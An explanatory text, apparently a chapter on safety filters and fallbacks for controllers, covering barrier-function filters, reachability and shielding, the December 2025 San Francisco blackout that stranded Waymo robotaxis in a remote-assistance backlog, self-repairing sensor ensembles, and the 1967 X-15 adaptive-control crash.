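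This filter tolerates some errors in the model. If the cart moves 30% faster than commanded, b still shrinks by only 13% per step and stays positive. But a sloping floor that adds 0.2 metres per second would push the cart into the wall, because the allowed speed reaches zero only at the wall. A robust version for slopes up to this one requires v ≤ b − 0.2, so the cart must be able to reverse when b is below 0.2.

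The designer also has to choose a b for which a safe action always exists. Distance alone would not work for the drone, because at 8 metres per second and one metre from the wall, no action can prevent a crash. Distance minus stopping distance would work if the drone could apply its full braking instantly. For complicated plants, a valid b is hard to find and often rules out many safe states.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by working backwards from the unsafe states. It usually needs a grid covering every possible state, so it quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

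Schoellig and colleagues describe two other methods that avoid computing a large safe set. A predictive safety filter uses the model to search for a plan that starts close to the policy's proposed action, respects every constraint and ends in a small region already known to be safe. Model predictive shielding simulates the policy's action followed by a fixed backup policy, and switches to the backup if the simulation doesn't end safely. Both methods move much of the computing to run time and need a model accurate enough to predict the whole path to safety.

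### The San Francisco blackout

When no automatic fallback is good enough, the controller can stop and call a person. Waymo's driverless taxis do this in some situations, and on 20 December 2025 far too many of them did it at the same time.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

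In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave more detail. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. (SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.)

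The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The table combines the two accounts with the start time the power company gave, as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025).

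| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The large outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | A dispatcher sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo then delays by 40 minutes |
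| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |

Waymo says it had no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours, but the substation incident shows that at least one car was already in the way. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

### How a backlog strands a fleet

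Waymo sets the size of its remote team using records of requests by city and time of day, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). This works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons.

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours on average. The team gets 400 requests an hour and spends 30 seconds on each, so three or four people are busy at a typical moment. If the requests are independent, a team of ten is enough that only about one request in 400 has to wait.

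Now all the traffic lights go out. Each moving car meets a dark signal every five minutes and sends a confirmation request at one in four of them, which adds three requests an hour per car. If the whole fleet kept moving, the team would get 2,800 requests an hour, but it can answer only 1,200. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the backlog levels off when the moving cars send 1,200 an hour. At 3.5 requests an hour each, that is about 343 cars. The other 457 are stopped and wait an average of 23 minutes.

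More staff would help, but the company would need to keep at least 24 people on duty in case of a rare afternoon like this. It would be cheaper to send the cars an alert that the area has a blackout. If they then sent requests at only one dark signal in 20, the team would get at most 880 requests an hour and could keep up.

A real backlog could be worse than this calculation suggests, because stopped cars can block each other. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this happened with some of the taxis. A car at the back of a jam can't move until the one in front does, so the order in which the team answers requests matters. Smith also warned that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays, as happened with Southwest's crew changes.

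### What changed, and what critics want

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. The company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had already given worldwide figures of about 70 remote workers on duty at a time and 3,000 cars.

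The California DMV announced rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote workers, and some parts take effect in stages. In August, a state bill on emergency response by remote operators and local technicians was awaiting a vote (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

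Critics mostly blame planning. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the former federal safety adviser Missy Cummings said a blackout is not an edge case because California often loses power. The city wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with local agencies. The city also reports that its dispatchers had trouble getting an effective response from Waymo's hotline during an emergency in June 2025.

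Waymo replies that its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and that the confirmation checks, which date from its early days, had worked in smaller outages. Both claims may be true, but a fallback that works for ten cars can fail when 800 need it at once.

Smith asks the more basic question of what should count as a safe stop. A car that waits in a traffic lane when it can't tell what to do avoids making a wrong move, but it can block an ambulance. Remote help also depends on a working connection, and some experts first suspected that lost mobile service had caused the jams. Remote workers can also give wrong answers. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

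Shared causes have stranded Waymo's cars again since then. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before suspending service (The Machine Record incident database, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Taking cars off the road early limits how many can get stuck, whatever the cause.

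### Adapting instead of handing over

A controller that adjusts itself to new conditions may not need a fallback. This is attractive for a robot that works far from any human, but the controller has to learn what to do differently, which is harder than detecting that conditions have changed.

Zhao's walking robot scored only about 26 when its torso was three or five times as heavy as normal. Retraining the whole controller for the heavier torso made the robot worse at walking with a normal one. Adding a single general correction to its actions lowered its score in normal conditions by 410 points. Zhao then trained a separate correction for each kind of change and switched it on only when the monitor recognised that change. This left normal walking about as good as before, but raised the score with a heavy torso by only 5 to 8 points. The improvement was statistically significant, but the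 robot still walked very badly.

With weaker motors, a correction trained in the same way seemed to lower the score by 17 points. The monitor also couldn't reliably tell unfamiliar changes apart, so a person had to define in advance which changes the robot might encounter.

Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, had more success with faulty sensors. They trained an ensemble in which each network sees a different random subset of the measurements. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it still choose sensible actions. Each network also reports how uncertain it is, as a variance, and the method combines the actions one at a time. If the combined action so far is μ̄ with variance σ̄², the next network's action μ changes it to

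μ̄ + k(μ − μ̄), where k = σ̄²/(σ̄² + σ²)

Suppose one network outputs an action of 2 with a variance of 1, and a less certain one outputs 10 with a variance of 9. Then k is 0.1 and the combined action is 2.8, close to the first network's output. After every step, the method trains all the networks towards the combined action, without human help.

Lemmel and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. A constant error in one joint sensor left the robot unable to walk. During 100 more training episodes, ensembles whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the measurements regained almost all of their original performance, but an ensemble whose networks received every measurement did not recover. When a sensor failed completely, the robot recovered only partly.

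These tests involved one kind of sensor fault at a time, and Lemmel and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot, where 100 episodes of stumbling could do a lot of damage. The method also assumes that a network outputs a large variance when its action is likely to be wrong. If a network is wrong but outputs a small variance, it pulls the combined action towards its mistake, and training then pushes the other networks towards the same mistake.

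### The X-15 crash

Adaptive control had a serious failure long before neural networks became common. The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from ordinary air to the edge of space. A small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing in very thin air, so no single gain suited the whole flight. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised its own gain until a small oscillation appeared and lowered it when the oscillation grew. By design, it operated near the limit of stability, where the aircraft responded best.

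The design worked well for years, and this aircraft set the X-15 programme's altitude record in 1963. On the aircraft's 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment affected the controls. The pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

The X-15 came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but still high enough that it might have recovered. Then the MH-96 began a strong oscillation in pitch. The tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could, so they lagged behind their commands, which reduced the loop's phase margin. The air became more than ten times denser as the aircraft fell, so the gain needed to come down, but the controller kept it too high. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

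The accident board mainly blamed the loss of heading that led to the spin. The adaptive controller did not cause the spin, but its oscillation prevented recovery from the dive. The 64 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence against such a failure. By the rule of three, they were compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in 21, and none had tested the controller in a high-speed dive after a spin.

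Designers can limit this risk by restricting how far and how fast a controller may change its own gain. They can also use gain scheduling, which calculates the gain from measured airspeed and altitude, so the controller can find the right setting without an oscillation. Gain scheduling works only for changes the designer has anticipated, and it depends on accurate sensor readings.
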